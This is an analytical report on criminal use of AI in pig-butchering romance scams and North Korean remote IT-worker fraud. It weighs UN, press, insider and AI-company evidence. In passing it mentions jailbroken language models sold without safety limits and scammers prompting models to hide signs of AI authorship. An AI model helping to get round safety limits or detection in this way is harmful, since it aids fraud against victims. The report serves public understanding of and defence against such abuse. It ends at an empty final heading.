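# AI in romance-baiting scams and North Korean IT-worker fraud

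## How the two frauds work and what the UN reported about AI

Romance baiting and the North Korean IT-worker scheme are online frauds in which a criminal keeps up a false identity with a target for weeks or months. In romance baiting, widely called "pig butchering", the fraudster builds affection or friendship by text and then steers the target into a fake investment. In the IT-worker scheme, North Korea places its own workers in remote technical jobs abroad under false identities and collects much of their pay. People running both frauds now use language models, which are AI systems such as ChatGPT that read and write text. They also use deepfakes, which are video, images or sound that AI has altered or made to show a person falsely. It is much less clear how much of the deception relies on these tools and how much people still do by hand.

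### From the first message to the last payment

Romance baiting has three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. Contact is usually a message from a stranger on social media or a dating app. The stranger is a persona, a person invented by the gang, often with photographs copied from someone else's profile. The gang may have picked the target from stolen personal data, which Telegram groups sell. In the trust-building stage, the persona chats with the target every day, asks for nothing, and occasionally mentions that an investment has done well.

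The theft begins when the persona recommends a trading app. *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes several cases. The security firm Sophos examined two apps in which a supposed coach told victims to buy cryptocurrency on a legitimate exchange and then move it to the fake platform. "Customer support" later locked them out and asked for a further 20 percent to release their money. In a scheme called Nicshare, the gang bought two existing apps from the Google and Apple stores and rebuilt them as investment platforms that displayed fake profits. It let investors withdraw some of these profits early on, which encouraged them to deposit more. More than 50 Thai victims lost over $22.7 million.

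Much of this work happens in scam compounds, guarded sites behind high walls and barbed wire where criminal companies run online fraud, often with trafficked workers. A compound's owner typically rents space to several gangs. Recruiters advertise well-paid jobs on Telegram, WeChat, TikTok and Facebook, and people who accept find that they cannot leave. UNODC's *Casinos, Money Laundering, Underground Banking, and Transnational Organized Crime* (2024) repeats a 2023 estimate by the UN human rights office that gangs were forcing more than 220,000 people to run scams in Cambodia and Myanmar alone. The UN's crime research institute, UNICRI (2026), has since given a figure of at least 300,000 people for the region that holds roughly three-quarters of known compounds.

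Most of the workers found in 2023 raids on three compounds in the Philippines had been recruited with false promises. They worked 16 to 18 hours a day, often without enough food, and their bosses withheld pay from those who missed their targets. Their tasks included romantic relationships with people in North America, Europe and Asia. At one site, the authorities judged several workers to be complicit, including people whom Philippine officials had earlier rescued from compounds in Myanmar. UNODC estimated that scam operations in one country of the Mekong region took in $300 to $400 per worker per day. A tool that lets each worker handle more conversations would therefore be worth paying for, even where labor is forced.

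### The IT-worker scheme, and what the frauds have in common

The IT-worker scheme targets companies that are hiring. A North Korean programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job with a stolen, borrowed or invented identity, passes the interviews and does at least some of the work. A helper in the employer's country may receive the company's computer and keep it running in a laptop farm, a home or office full of such machines, so that the worker appears to be logging in from that country. The scheme makes money mainly from salaries, though some workers also steal data or extort the employer.

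In security, pretexting means deceiving someone with an invented identity and story, as when a caller pretends to be a bank clerk. In multi-turn pretexting, the fraudster keeps the story up over many messages. Both frauds depend on this because the money comes late. A romance-baiting target who grows suspicious in the third week has probably paid nothing yet, and a programmer fired after a month has earned only a month's wage. Every exchange also risks exposing the fraudster, who might forget a detail from two weeks earlier or refuse too many video calls.

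Kim Sawyer, a former university professor in Melbourne, and Sawyer's partner lost over $2.5 million to a fake investment plan. Sawyer told UN News (2026) that the scammer worked by "appearing credible every time". Sawyer also remembered a British accent and a good command of financial terms, neither of which requires AI. Appearing this credible is harder for a compound worker, who may be writing to many targets at once, in a foreign language, as a person of another age or sex. One would expect AI to help with these difficulties.

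### What UNODC found in 2024

The January 2024 report dealt mainly with casinos and money laundering. AI was a minor topic, and UNODC (2024) did not mention it in the launch statement. The analysts warned that chatbots and deepfakes "risk becoming a favoured tool" of fraudsters, but this was a forecast, and they acknowledged that data were limited. They gave no example of a gang using a chatbot. They described fraudsters turning harvested photographs into fake profiles and into "masks" that get past the face checks of banks and exchanges, again without an example. They mentioned malware only as a new line of business for the gangs and did not link it to AI.

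UNODC had more evidence of face-swapping. It reproduced Telegram advertisements for the software and cited a study by Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, that found 1,530 percent more deepfake incidents in the Asia-Pacific region in 2023 than in 2022. Since 88 percent of the deepfake cases in the study came from the cryptocurrency industry, the increase probably reflects attempts to pass exchanges' identity checks more than courtship by chat. The report also describes two Chinese police cases from April 2023. In Fuzhou, a man took a WeChat video call from what looked like a close friend and sent $590,000 within ten minutes. In Anhui province, scammers used a swapped face and a synthetic voice to pass as another man's friend. Both are deepfake frauds, but they differ greatly from romance baiting because the fraudsters exploited trust that a real friend had already built, and in Fuzhou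 the impersonation had to last only a few minutes.

UNODC's October report included a separate, substantial section on AI. Its analysts had been monitoring hundreds of Telegram marketplaces and forums that serve criminal groups in the region, and most of the new evidence came from these.

| Use of AI | Evidence in UNODC's October 2024 report |
|---|---|
| Scripts and chat messages | Telegram advertisements for "creative writing" and for semi-automated engagement with clients |
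| Translation | Advertisements for text, voice and screenshot translation; two named products, TranGPT and HelloWorld |
| Fake profiles and identities | A general statement; the security firm Group-IB's analysis of phone malware that collects victims' face scans and identity documents |
| Face-swapping and voice-swapping | More than ten vendors on Telegram; accounts of individual frauds from police and one company |
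| Malicious code | 17 "jailbroken" language models (models without their safety limits) under discussion or on sale, of uncertain effectiveness; a demonstration by researchers at University College Dublin |
| Profiling of victims | A statement that evidence is increasing, without a case |

The advertisements are good evidence of supply. Some vendors offered same-day, on-site installation in several Southeast Asian countries, which suggests they had customers nearby. Their face-swapping software combined publicly available parts: YOLOv5, a model that finds the face in each video frame, and Google's FaceMesh, which maps points on that face so that the substituted face follows the operator's expressions. Sellers of translation tools pitched them for "customer development", their euphemism for the trust-building stage. They often bundled translation with emulators, ordinary programs that run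 many phone accounts on one computer. An emulator lets a worker switch between personas and send scripted messages at varying typing speeds, so part of the automation that UNODC described involves no AI.

UNODC reported less about actual use. In the largest case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes, and the firm lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). In Lamphun, Thailand, scammers made video calls using the face and voice of a real policewoman. Here too the fraudsters posed as real people or officials and relied largely on their standing to persuade victims. The closest example to a long relationship was a pattern of sextortion reported by ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese non-profit. Gangs befriended victims through fake profiles, used deepfakes on recorded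 video calls and then blackmailed them.

The October report's most direct evidence on how far the gangs had automated their work is in a footnote. UNODC noted there that groups in the region still preferred human models for romance and investment fraud because the real-time deepfake software on sale was not good enough. The gangs also could not fully automate the chat, because chatbots were poor at communicating feelings. UNODC expected both problems to be solved "imminently", and the tools it was describing are now more than two years old. In the autumn of 2024, though, it judged that people were carrying on the relationships with help from AI.

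### The "600 percent" figure

Another figure from the same report was quoted much more widely than that footnote. UNODC reported "more than a 600 per cent increase in mentions of deepfake-related content" on the platforms it monitored between February and July 2024, citing its own internal research. The accompanying chart plots mentions of deepfake keywords on selected Telegram marketplaces and forums, on a scale that ends at 2,000. A 600 percent increase is a sevenfold rise, so even if the final count were 2,000, the starting count would have been under 300.

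UNODC (2024) was the first to treat the increase in mentions as an increase in crimes, citing it in the launch statement as evidence of a rise in "AI-driven crimes involving deepfakes". Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Fraud Cost up to $37bn in Southeast Asia Last Year* then dropped the word "mentions" and reported a 600 percent increase in the content itself. By the following spring, JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025) described the figure as a surge in deepfake content tied to fraud.

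A count of mentions can show that people in these markets were talking about deepfakes more than before, and probably that sellers had noticed a demand. It does not measure how many gangs bought the software, how many used it on a target, or whether the target believed it. A vendor who posts one advertisement in fifty groups may add fifty mentions, and a buyer who complains that the face froze during a call adds another. Interpreting the count also requires knowing whether total traffic on the platforms grew over the same months and whether the analysts followed the same groups throughout.

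Counts of this kind can jump for reasons that have little to do with crime. UNODC supported its own figure by citing the firm Point Predictive, which had searched more than 10 million messages from 25 Telegram fraud forums and found that mentions of related keywords rose 900 percent in a single month, March 2024. Deepfake fraud is unlikely to have grown tenfold in that month. Together with the vendors and the police cases, the 600 percent figure makes it plausible that use was growing in 2024, but it doesn't measure how fast.

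### Losses, and the reports of 2025 and 2026

UNODC's loss estimates are easy to misread in a similar way. The figure for 2023, between $18 billion and $37 billion, covers scams of every kind against victims in 12 countries and territories of East and Southeast Asia, with or without AI. For each place the analysts took the losses that victims had reported and scaled them up for under-reporting:

estimated loss = reported loss × (100 ÷ reporting rate in percent)

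If victims report $1 billion and the reporting rate is 20 percent, the estimate is $5 billion; at 10 percent it is $10 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on the reporting rate, which is hard to measure. UNODC also multiplied the estimated workforce of scam centers in ten Southeast Asian countries by average takings per worker, which gave $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year. It warned that both inputs were uncertain, and neither calculation includes AI as a factor.

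In April 2025 UNODC followed with *Inflection Point*, a report mostly about the syndicates' geographic spread. In a statement published by Scoop as *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, Benedikt Hofmann, then UNODC's acting regional representative, said the syndicates were expanding globally, partly through natural growth and partly as "a hedging against future risks" in case enforcement in Southeast Asia continued. The discussion of AI focused on the trade in criminal tools. Blackburn (2025), in *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns*, listed AI and deepfakes alongside malware, stolen data and new online markets as the groundwork for crime as a service, in which specialists sell tools to gangs that could not build them.

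UNODC's next regional report, published on July 21, 2026, gives a much larger loss estimate, again for scams in general. McPherson, writing for Reuters that day, reported the range for 2025 as $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, and gave "at least $88 billion" in the opening line. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) dropped a digit from the lower bound, printing "8.3 billion to USD$114.1 billion".

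Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) described losses as at least tripling since 2023. Compared with the range UNODC published in 2024, the upper bound has grown about 3.1 times and the lower bound about 4.9 times. But some of that growth comes from wider geographic coverage, because the 2025 range includes Australia and New Zealand and the earlier one did not.

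The 2026 report discusses AI more than its predecessors did, but the figures that circulated with it do not measure AI use in romance baiting. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* noted that UNODC had documented criminals' use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. The 42 percent rise it cited next was in "malvertising", the spreading of malware through legitimate advertising networks. At the launch, Inshik Sim, who coordinated the report, spoke of "a huge jump in AI-generated child sexual images" (Fortune, 2026), which is a different crime. AI may have contributed to the growth in losses since 2023, but over the same period the syndicates also spread to new countries, exploited corruption and found new sources of revenue, and UNODC's totals do not separate these causes.

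## What workers' testimony and company records show about AI in scam operations

UNODC drew most of its evidence on AI from people selling AI tools, whereas Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed the people who used them. Between 2022 and 2025 they spoke to 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

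### How workers used ChatGPT

In late 2024 the researchers added questions about AI and put them to 34 insiders, all of whom said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Thirty reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

Workers mostly pasted text into ChatGPT and copied the result into the chat with the target. Some asked it to rewrite a rough draft in a style such as "upper-class professional". Others used it to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and French, or pasted in the target's side of the conversation and asked for a reply. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because "you can ask it to use different emotional tones".

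Workers also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face. Members of one all-male team, who posed as soldiers, used a particular laptop whenever a target wanted a call, so that several of them could share one persona. A Vietnamese worker used software that made her features look more East Asian. Real-time deepfakes were evidently good enough for a short call to reassure a target, although UNODC had judged in autumn 2024 that they were not yet good enough for romance fraud.

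Fewer insiders described attempts to automate the work. Some gangs had a model write many variations of the opening "wrong number" text. Managers handed out collections of prompts that had worked before. In small trials, one worker used a model to answer several targets at once.

The researchers called a practice "routine" if at least 75 percent of the 34 people described it (26 or more) and "emerging" if fewer than 35 percent did (11 or fewer). They gave these ranges for broad categories, and all the language uses share one range, so it is unclear how many workers used ChatGPT to compose their replies and how many used it only to translate.

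The 34 interviewees are not a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and accepted only people who were physically safe, which favors those who had already got out. The interviews can't establish what share of compounds used ChatGPT, but 34 out of 34 would be an unlikely result if few gangs had used it. A Kenyan named Okindo, whom traffickers held at the KK Park compound in Myanmar, gave a similar account in Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). He worked in a room with hundreds of other forced laborers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages to Americans.

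### Why the gangs kept their workers

Gressel and colleagues write that 87 percent of scam labor consists of conversational tasks that a language model could readily take over. The figure comes from the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers pieced together its structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by HR personnel. About 260 of its people, or 87 percent, worked on contact and trust-building, and the rest handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. The claim that a model could do the work of those 260 is the researchers' own judgment. Nobody told them of a gang that had fully automated trust-building or the whole fraud. Some gangs had bots send the greetings, but a person took over once the target replied.

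Insiders gave cost as the main reason. Trafficked labor was still cheaper than using a model through an API, which lets software send requests to the model without a person typing them. The paper contains no prices or wages to support this, but the economics of forced labor make it believable. Unlike a model, a captive can bring in money without ever winning a target's trust. Compounds recover part of what workers cost by charging them for amenities (one insider's bill included "breathing seaside air"), and some sell workers their freedom. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

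The cost argument applies only to replacing workers altogether. Giving a worker the free version of ChatGPT costs almost nothing, which may be why the gangs did that first. The insiders spoke in 2024 and 2025, when API prices were falling, so the argument may no longer hold for some gangs.

The gangs had a different reason for keeping people on extraction, which insiders thought too important to hand to a machine. Workers who had won a target's trust passed the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. Gressel and colleagues attribute this account to all 145 insiders in one part of their paper and to 127 of them in another, but by either count the handoff was the norm. Extraction is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The person doing it has to improvise when the target resists, while the gang fakes transactions and launders the proceeds.

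### Software built for the work

Some gangs bought software that spared workers the copying and pasting. The Associated Press and the PBS program "FRONTLINE" published an investigation of the software in June 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the reporters had tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs from scam centers. They also interviewed 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers.

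Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) opens with one of these workers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil of southern India, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. Koorimannil posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each target fall in love. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. He used software called KT, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026). He said he was beaten for poor results. He eventually paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) for his release.

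The Associated Press did not explain in its methodology how it arrived at the figure of 50,000. It works out at nearly 1,700 new people a day, whereas Koorimannil remembered chatting with a little over 100 in a typical shift, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message. Even 100 conversations in a 16-hour shift would leave less than ten minutes for each, and few people could manage that in a dozen languages without machine translation.

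The reporters worked with C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, to find out what the software did. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines KT and a rival suite called 007TG, which scammers in the Philippines had used. Di Girolamo downloaded some of the programs and searched their code for the underlying AI models.

| Software | What it offered | Models identified |
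|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Chat on 14 platforms in over 100 languages; a roleplay bot that retains details the worker feeds it and suggests replies | GPT-4 for the roleplay bot; ChatGPT and other services for translation; a Gemini chatbot |
| SCRM Champion (007TG) | Chat on 15 platforms; automated and suggested replies; a system for tracking targets and passing them between workers | OpenAI models, but encryption hid which ones and whether there were others |
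| CloudSeven (007TG) | Remote monitoring of workers' screens; AI-generated reports on their behavior | Connections to more than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen |

The roleplay bot is most relevant to long deceptions. A worker posing as an engineer could load it with engineering knowledge and get plausible answers to a target's technical questions weeks later. KT's tools also let Chinese-speaking supervisors translate and read any chat. SCRM Champion advertised "sentiment analysis", which tracks changes of mood in the target's replies. Di Girolamo thought managers could use it to judge a worker's performance.

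This evidence shows what the tools could do, but not how often workers switched on the automated replies or whether a person checked each one before it went out. The code also doesn't show which of CloudSeven's models a compound chose, so the Chinese models on the list don't contradict the ban that insiders described. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* acknowledges that the software has legitimate uses. The makers of 007TG shut it down in December 2025 and blamed hackers.

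TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, tracked payments for the reporters and found that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. AI Incident Database's *Pig-butchering scammers* reports that payment records tie 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. It is unknown how much of that money came from using the software. In Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), Ari Redbord, TRM Labs' head of policy, forecast a world of AI agents in which "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore". But in the compound where Koorimannil had worked, people still did the chatting, while supervisors with electric batons patrolled the desks.

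### OpenAI's "Date Bait" case

AI companies have another kind of evidence, because they can read what scammers typed into their products. The most automated romance scam OpenAI has described is "Date Bait", in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely in Cambodia, who were targeting young men in Indonesia.

The scammers first had ChatGPT write ads for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They paid to run the ads on social media, targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked reached an AI chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. It asked them to choose from a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent them to Telegram with a promo code.

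On Telegram, people using ChatGPT and software that called OpenAI's models through the API both wrote messages for the receptionist personas. The messages grew more romantic and sexually explicit, then invited the target to join a dating platform, "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of supposedly available women and a feed of AI-generated announcements about other clients' prizes.

Once a victim trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over, a human scammer who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The mentor pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card, backing a "chosen girl" in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers then invented a fee or settlement to get a final payment, which they called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah (roughly $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000) to correct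 a data error. When the victim had sent all he could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case closed.

The hand-over to a mentor matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, except that here the person extracting the money also used ChatGPT. Only a narrow part of the operation ran without a person. A man who contacts an escort service expects a receptionist to be brisk and follow a script, so the chatbot's role was much easier to sustain than that of a persona who must seem in love for two months. OpenAI called the combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual.

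### Translation, personas and job advertisements

In OpenAI's other cases, people did more of the work themselves. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, that targeted men over 40, many of them in medical professions. The scammers posed as young women, using photographs at least partly copied from real influencers, and began by commenting on the men's posts about golf. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes they gave it a persona's name, education, job and hobbies and asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman. Within days they moved the target to a more private app, and later they boasted of profits made on a relative's advice. When a target asked for photographs, they made excuses, which was easier than making a deepfake. Many attempts failed, and some targets called out the scam or told the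 scammer to leave them alone.

By October 2025 one group, likely also Cambodian, was using ChatGPT to write full biographies for imaginary investment experts. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the group's members often pasted in messages from targets and asked the model to continue the conversation as the expert. A second group lured people by text message into WhatsApp chats where half a dozen "investors" seemed to be discussing their profits. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Some scammers had started telling the model to leave out em-dashes to make their messages look less like AI writing. OpenAI concluded that most of the gangs were fitting AI into existing methods.

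OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Poipet, a Cambodian border city, that used ChatGPT to help run a compound as well as its frauds. The network mixed romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The report reproduces AI-generated advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, housing and visas. Recruiters have used such offers to trap people, so these advertisements may have contributed directly to trafficking. Other users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine what had happened to any particular worker.

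In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a Telegram bot for romance scammers who lacked a compound's resources. The bot was built on several AI models and had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure indicates demand but doesn't measure fraud, because a user might have tried the bot once or defrauded someone with it every day.

### How much weight the company reports can bear

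These reports have a great advantage over interviews because they are based on what scammers actually typed. Like the interviews, they show scammers using AI mainly to translate and write messages. That was true in nearly every case, including a scheme in OpenAI's February 2026 report in which scammers posed as lawyers and offered to recover money lost to earlier frauds.

But a company sees only the activity on its own accounts. OpenAI could not follow the 2025 romance chats into the messaging apps or see whether anyone paid. Purpose-built software makes scam activity harder to trace, because a worker using KT may have no ChatGPT account, and the requests may reach OpenAI mixed together under the vendor's name. OpenAI banned three accounts based on information from the Associated Press, and its Poipet investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp.

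Companies also choose which cases to publish, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how common the practice is. Careless scammers are probably over-represented. For example, some users in the "Date Bait" investigation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Scammers who run a model on their own computers would not appear in these records. OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them has the same problem, because nobody can count the scams that went unnoticed.

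The figures for harm come from the scammers' own messages, which suggested that the "Date Bait" network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI said it could not verify these claims, and workers who report to violent bosses have a strong motive to exaggerate.

OpenAI also warned against crediting AI with a scam's success. It judged that how a gang reached its targets, whether by mass texts or carefully targeted ads, played a significant role regardless of how much AI the gang used. Targeted ads seem to have been a key factor in "Date Bait". This conclusion is convenient for a company whose product the scammers were using, and OpenAI admitted that its evidence was too fragmentary for reliable comparisons. It is still plausible, because scammers can't use even a very persuasive chatbot to take money from people who never reply.

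### Raids and relocation

Gressel and colleagues expected police pressure to affect whether gangs use workers or language models. Closing compounds might push the surviving gangs toward automation, because a gang that runs on language models has no dormitories to raid.

In Myanmar, the gangs seem to have mostly moved. The military government began demolishing KK Park in October 2025, and some of the devices active there shortly before the raids were active at a new site near Hpakalu by January. The Associated Press used satellite images to verify 25 compounds that had appeared or grown significantly since the crackdown.

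As part of its crackdown, Cambodia had by early 2026 extradited Chen Zhi, whom Di Girolamo describes as a scam boss, to China. Di Girolamo called this only preliminary progress. The Poipet network that OpenAI disrupted that year was still offering to fly in new chatters and house them.

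## How North Korean IT workers use AI to get and keep remote jobs

A North Korean IT worker has to deceive a recruiter for a few weeks and then colleagues for as long as the job lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described groups that used AI throughout this process, from inventing the applicant to doing the job, though neither company traced any one hire from start to finish.

### Persona and application

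The worker starts with an identity, often one stolen or rented from a real person. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's label for these workers, describes a public online repository, found in October 2024, where suspected workers had stored résumés, email accounts, payment records and guides to identity theft. They appear to have used an AI app called Faceswap to put their own faces on stolen identity documents. They had also given their portraits more professional-looking backgrounds, and two résumés carried different versions of the same photograph.

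The workers next need a career history. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose users had the company's models write résumés, online profiles and cover letters, often tailored to specific job listings. The users also invented referees to vouch for the applicants. OpenAI published the case in February 2025 and banned dozens of accounts.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), by June some users were running scripts in a loop to automatically produce résumés from job descriptions, lists of skills and persona profiles. OpenAI thought there were two kinds of user. Core operators worked on the automation, looked into software for tracking applications, and wrote advertisements for contractors. The likely contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and to draft messages asking the core operators about pay and personas. Some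 of these people may have been in Africa.

In both cases OpenAI said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It connected them to North Korea because their methods matched ones that Microsoft, Google and others had publicly attributed to the scheme. Later evidence supports the division of labor. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes workers paying freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for as many jobs as possible by hand. Paying people to submit applications was evidently still worthwhile more than a year after OpenAI saw the scripts.

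Workers who pose as several applicants at once have to manage each one's messages. Okta, which sells login software, traced the AI services used by people whom US authorities and others had identified as North Korean agents. The Record's *North Korean IT workers seen using AI tools to scam firms* reports that these included services for handling several personas' email and phone messages. CrowdStrike, a security firm, told Fortune (2025) that the workers had used AI to help forge thousands of identities.

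### The interview

There is good evidence that applicants use AI to decide what to say in interviews. The accounts OpenAI banned had generated answers to technical and behavioral questions, some of them during live interviews. Anthropic found users rehearsing with Claude and getting its help during coding tests. OpenAI did not see the February group use its speech-to-speech tools, so those applicants were presumably reading answers off a screen.

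Applicants also change how they sound. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that they have used voice-changing software in interviews to mask their accents.

The evidence on live deepfakes is weaker. In January 2025, the FBI warned that workers had used AI and face-swapping in video interviews (FBI, 2025). According to *Половина хакерських атак на технологічну галузь США належить Північній Кореї* (Сизов, 2026), CrowdStrike also claimed, in a report covering April 2025 to May 2026, that workers replace their faces in real time and support the disguise with stolen passports and driver's licenses. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in its interviews. Live face-swapping has very probably happened, since several organizations that investigate these cases report it. But their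 statements are general, with no count of interviews and no recording that outsiders could examine.

Microsoft was more cautious, saying in mid-2025 that it had not itself seen workers combine AI voice and video. It suggested that if they did, they might no longer need other people to stand in for them. But the FBI has since reported that by October 2026 workers were paying Americans to appear on camera and freelancers abroad to sit interviews for them. Using a human stand-in avoids the problems of a swapped face, which can break up when the person moves quickly or holds a document in front of it.

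The core operators in OpenAI's June case had researched OBS Studio and VDO.Ninja, which together can feed video from another device into a call. OpenAI thought such tools might defeat identity checks that rely on live video. However, the FBI has found workers using the same two tools to connect to their employers' laptops, so finding these tools on a computer is weak evidence of a deepfake.

### The laptop farm, the job and the wages

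Once hired, the worker has the company's laptop sent to a laptop farm. The helper who runs it installs remote-desktop software or attaches a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) device, which sends the screen image to the worker and relays keystrokes back. In ASIS International's *Recruitment Red Flags*, FBI agent Elizabeth Pelker says that most homes in these cases hold one or two laptops, but that the bureau has found as many as 90 in one home.

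According to the FBI, the workers now spread their laptops across more homes so that a single raid does less damage. The seizure figures fit that account. In 2025, the Justice Department reported seizing about 200 computers in raids on nearly 30 laptop farms, or roughly seven per farm. In September 2026, agents took 187 devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, fewer than five per home.

People do the physical work at this stage, and AI supplies text and advice. Users in OpenAI's two cases wrote posts with AI to recruit laptop hosts, asked it how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country, and got its help coding tools that move the mouse automatically. The FBI noted in May 2024 that some helpers were also buying access to AI models on the workers' behalf. An AI company may then see what looks like an ordinary American customer.

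Users asked OpenAI's models for help with the code, bug fixes and messages to colleagues that the job requires. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked irregular hours or had logged in from an unauthorized country. The requests for cover stories are the clearest evidence of AI helping to keep up the false identity after hiring. Microsoft also found workers using AI to keep their tone consistent across email, chat and documents, although many of the requests, such as "help me respond to this email", would look innocent on their own.

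AI may also help a worker hold several jobs, which Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) lists among the main uses it found. The work is still demanding. "Jo", a suspected North Korean whom Nisos hired so it could watch him, usually started by 5 a.m. Eastern time and often worked six days a week, according to NBC News' *He was a perfect hire*. Other workers pass assignments to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighboring countries, for a fraction of the salary.

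Helpers then move the wages out of the employer's country. *North Korea's army of fake IT workers*, published in The Week, reports that workers often receive cryptocurrency or use digital payment platforms, and that bank payments pass through countries such as China. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government keeps 85 to 90 percent of the revenue. Anthropic did not describe Claude handling any of the money.

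### What the workers used Claude for

Anthropic's August 2025 case includes a breakdown of how suspected North Korean workers used Claude.

| Type of use | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| Programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and the systems behind an app) | 3% |

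Most of the North Korean IT workers' recorded AI use went into doing their jobs rather than getting hired. Programming made up 90 percent of the activity, and Anthropic separately estimated that about 80 percent of use was consistent with a job the worker already held.

These percentages don't show whether AI mattered more before or after hiring. A job can last for months, whereas a model can write a résumé in a minute, so programming would make up most of the recorded activity even if AI made its biggest difference in the interview. Anthropic did not define the unit of "activity", and the table has no row for emails or invented career histories, which Anthropic describes elsewhere. Workers may also have used other products to apply for jobs. OpenAI gave no percentages, but its two cases contain far more about applications.

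Still, the breakdown points to a difference from romance baiting. A romance scammer offers only conversation, while an IT worker can deliver working code. An employer who is happy with the code has less reason to wonder who wrote it, so AI that improves the work also helps the worker maintain a false identity.

### Do the workers depend completely on AI?

Anthropic wrote of the North Korean IT workers' "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles" and said they did not appear able to write code, fix problems or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send, but Anthropic believed AI had removed that limit.

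Anthropic's staff wrote examples to illustrate what the users asked, including how to use Outlook, how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, and what a smiley means. If the real requests were as basic, some of the users were probably beginners.

A North Korean IT worker's request for Claude's help doesn't show what the worker could have done without it. Skilled programmers also ask about unfamiliar tools and hand over routine code to save time, and someone juggling several jobs has more reason to do so. Any work the workers did without Claude would not appear in Claude's usage records. The user may also have been a hired freelancer rather than a programmer trained in North Korea. Finding out what the workers can do alone would require watching known workers do their jobs without AI.

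Anthropic also said the workers were holding jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue. In its full report, it attributed this to "public reporting". In the shorter summary on its website, it omitted that attribution and said it had "discovered" operatives using Claude to get and keep such jobs.

The scheme had placed workers in US companies before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Microsoft cites a US government finding that more than 300 US companies, including several in the Fortune 500, unknowingly employed North Korean IT workers between 2020 and 2022. Some employers told investigators that these workers were among their most talented. Anthropic acknowledges that the operation is older than language models. At least some of the workers, then, could get and keep these jobs without language models.

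AI may at least let North Korea use people who would once have failed the interview or lost the job. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the security firm Huntress has seen applicants moving into healthcare, sales and marketing. Many of those jobs need fluent English, which language models could help with. But applicants may also be moving because technology companies have become harder to fool. If a model could do the whole job, there would be little reason to pay a freelancer to do it.

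### What the prosecutions add

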